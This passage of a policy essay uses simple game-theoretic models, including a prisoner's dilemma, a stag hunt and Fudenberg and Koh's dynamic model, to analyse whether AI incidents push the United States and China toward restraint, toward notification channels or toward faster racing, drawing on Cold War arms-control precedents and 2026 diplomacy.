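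Two states each choose between restraint and racing in AI development. If both choose restraint, each receives 3. If only one races, it receives 5 and the other receives −3. If both race, each receives 1. Each state's payoff then falls by 100 times the probability its leaders assign to a disaster that would hit both states. This probability is zero if both choose restraint, *q* if one races and *p* if both race.

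| Outcome for a state | Before subtracting the risk | Low perceived risk (*q* = 0.5%, *p* = 1%) | Higher perceived risk (*q* = 3%, *p* = 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| It restrains while the other races | −3 | −3.5 | −6 |
| Both race | 1 | 0 | −5 |

At the low perceived risk, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings it 4.5 instead of 3 if the other restrains itself, and 0 instead of −3.5 if the other races. So both race and receive 0, although both would have preferred the 3 that mutual restraint would have brought. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory, classifies races for AI capabilities as one. In one scenario, a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with a rival, and the minister's worst outcome is to keep to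 the limits while the rival secretly builds more.

Now suppose that an incident convinces both governments that the danger is six times as high. If the other state holds back, restraint yields 3 and racing yields 2, so restraint is better. But if the other state races, racing yields −5 and restraint yields −6, so racing is still better. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence has this structure. According to the paper, states would want to race only if superintelligence promised a decisive military advantage, which is also when the risks of war and loss of control would be greatest.

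The incident has made restraint possible but still risky. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself only if it believes its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The confidence it needs depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is, as the following values show (*p* is always twice *q*).

| Perceived risk if one state races (*q*) | When restraint is the better choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Never |
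| 2.5% | If the rival is more than 75% likely to restrain |
| 3% | If the rival is more than 50% likely to restrain |
| 3.5% | If the rival is more than 25% likely to restrain |
| Above 4% | Always |

More fear can therefore partly make up for less trust, and vice versa. An incident increases fear. Verification increases trust because a government that can check on its rival has less need to guess. It also reduces the gain from cheating, since the other side can respond before it falls far behind. The game leaves out the possibility that inspectors will discover secrets that help their own country race.

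Both governments must also change their minds. If the incident frightens only one of them and the other still believes the risk is low, the unconcerned state will race whatever the other does. The frightened state knows this and will race too, because a payoff of −5 is better than −6. An incident may therefore change nothing if one government considers it a catastrophe and the other considers it a foreign company's embarrassment, even if the first is right.

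### What a more detailed model adds

Unlike players in a one-move game, real rivals can watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a pause to full speed. Safety methods improve at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's technology goes beyond what these methods can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good, and the risk does not fall as the technology moves further ahead. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

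They find three situations, much like those in the table above. If the risk is low, racing is stable, but lasting joint restraint from an equal start is not. If the risk is intermediate, both racing and a slower pace are stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects. If the risk is high, only the slower pace is stable. Faster progress in safety and more patience about profits both favour restraint. But a race remains possible even if safety methods improve almost as fast as the technology can develop.

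In the slower pattern, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond safety, then pauses until either safety methods or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing until it has caught up. This is awkward for Washington and Beijing because Chinese leaders might accept the arrangement, but an American administration that sees its lead as protection would be letting that lead disappear.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Verification that covered only public products would miss this period, when some of the breaches of 2026 happened.

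Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a pause does not make existing systems safe. If a model is already too capable for current safety methods, the danger continues until those methods improve enough to handle it. In the simpler game, the risk falls to zero as soon as both states restrain themselves, which may make restraint look better than it is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether incidents lead rivals to cooperate. In its model the winner takes nearly everything, so a warning shot does little to reduce the pressure to be first. It may even speed up the race if a player rates its own chances above its rival's. According to the paper, a warning shot would matter only if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example through liability rules.

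In the two-state game, a similar pessimism is justified if one racing state is as dangerous as two, so that *q* equals *p*. A state whose rival is racing then faces the same risk of disaster whatever it does, so that risk doesn't affect its decision. Racing gives it 1 and slowing down gives it −3, so it races however frightened it is. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether slowing down alone would make the world noticeably safer. An incident can help if leaders think it would, but probably won't if they think their rival would cause the disaster anyway, unless the two states can slow down together.

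### Why a notification channel comes before limits

A government that accepts a limit on AI development gives up some of its lead, or its chance of catching up, in return for a promise it may be unable to check. A notification channel requires much less, because both states can keep competing and still warn each other when something has gone wrong. Each state also has its own reason to send a warning, since a rival that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate.

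In the game, suppose a channel would prevent one in ten of the disasters that racing might cause. At the higher perceived risk, the chance of disaster when both race falls from 6 to 5.4 per cent. Each state gains 0.6 without having to trust the other to slow down. If the expense, embarrassment and lost secrets that come with the channel amount to less than 0.6, both should want it.

By making a race slightly safer, the channel may also make restraint slightly less urgent. With the numbers above, a state would have to be 65 per cent confident of its rival's restraint before restraining itself, up from 50 per cent without the channel. A channel may therefore not be a first step towards limits. This would still be a poor reason to refuse warnings, especially since regular contact might raise a state's confidence in its rival by more than 15 percentage points.

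During the Cold War, the superpowers generally agreed on ways to prevent accidental war before they agreed to limit weapons. They set up the hotline in 1963 and signed their agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971, a year before they first limited their long-range missiles. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a partial exception, because they signed it less than two months after the hotline agreement. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries had a good chance of detecting from a distance, but it allowed tests underground. So governments could agree on a limit quickly when they did not need to let inspectors in.

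Nobody can easily observe AI development from abroad. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its confidential models and training methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, argues that cooperation with limited, mutually agreed verification is unlikely to increase the danger of military escalation, and that it would reduce both the risks of AI and the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. That may be right, but governments would first have to agree on checks that confirm compliance without revealing the technology.

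The measures of 2026 fit this explanation. In September the United States and China paired the AI channel with a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) mentions no plan to slow development among those Bessent outlined on 10 November, and notes that he did not say whether the channel was working. The Straits Times reported that he later insisted the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

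Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI makes him more willing to permit safety talks with China. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he also calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both judgements make sense if the talks require few concessions, since a leader who feels ahead risks little by exchanging warnings but has the most to lose from a limit. The same article quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Each addition would make the channel more useful but would also require governments to reveal more.

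### Companies, weaker states and coincidence

Incidents may have had less influence than the table suggests. Large companies sometimes want common rules regardless of incidents, because a single rule is easier to follow than many national ones and can burden smaller competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of calls to slow AI development have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

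This explanation fits the Paris Declaration fairly well, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. It partly fits the Chernobyl conventions, because governments wanted to protect their nuclear industries. It does not explain the US–China channel, which puts no public duty on companies. Altman did ask the Security Council for secure lines between governments, but American officials had proposed an alert system to China three days earlier.

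Even where companies had a motive, an incident may have prompted them to act on it. Companies want uniform rules fairly constantly, but agreements come in bursts. If commercial interest were the main cause, we would expect companies to have pressed just as hard in the quiet months before the breaches. They had made some voluntary promises by then, so the incidents probably strengthened an existing motive.

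Weaker states cannot match the leading powers, so they gain from any rule that binds those powers. Countries without reactors argued for nuclear safety in 1986, and Norway and Finland organised the appeal of September 2026. This interest helps explain who proposes and signs broad rules, but not why the leading powers would agree to be bound, and in 2026 they did not agree. Weaker states may still make an agreement easier once the leading powers want one. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that middle powers such as Singapore and Switzerland can offer neutral venues, and that some middle powers control important parts of the supply chain.

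Leaders also want results to announce, which was one reason for the channel. After the Shenzhen summit in November, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Trump was "Xi's best option" for containing the dispute over chips. A government that badly needs good relations may sign a modest agreement on almost any subject, so this motive explains when an agreement is signed better than what it says.

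If newsworthy AI incidents happened at random, once every two months on average, about 78 per cent of AI agreements would follow one within three months, even if no incident had ever influenced a negotiator. Severe reactor accidents are much rarer. If they happen about once a decade, the chance that one would fall in the five months before a treaty by coincidence is only about 4 per cent. Timing alone is therefore decent evidence that Chernobyl influenced the treaty that followed it, but almost no evidence that AI incidents influenced AI agreements.

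The content of AI agreements is better evidence of what prompted them than their timing is. Because the 2026 promises were about incident reports and unreleased models, the case that the breaches led to them is stronger than timing alone would justify.

### How incidents can deepen rivalry

An incident can also make cooperation less likely. If people blame a rival for it, leaders may trust the rival's promises less. In the example with *q* at 3 per cent, a government that had been 60 per cent confident of its rival's restraint would have restrained itself. If an accusation reduces its confidence to 40 per cent, it will race, even though it takes the danger more seriously than before.

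A frightened government may also conclude that it must develop the technology first because it trusts itself to be more careful than its rivals. Bessent's argument for keeping the American lead over Chinese models is close to this, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about American agents. If both governments reason this way, each new incident gives them a reason to speed up.

The secrecy and ambiguity of AI incidents add to this danger. Some researchers have proposed that governments keep the peace by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres if it races too far ahead. *Against racing to AGI* argues more generally that deterrence could buy time for cooperation. But governments that expect sabotage will suspect it whenever a data centre fails, so an ordinary malfunction could set off the retaliation that the threat was meant to prevent. A working channel between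 the governments would be most valuable then, though the victim would also have the least reason to believe a denial.

Finally, a demonstration or incident can make a dangerous ability look more attractive. The G7's concern about Claude Mythos soon turned into a dispute over who could use it. A successful attack by an AI agent might likewise persuade one ministry that such agents need strict limits and another that the country's armed forces need better agents. The first ministry would then see less to gain from racing and the second would see more, so the government's response may depend on which ministry its head consults first.
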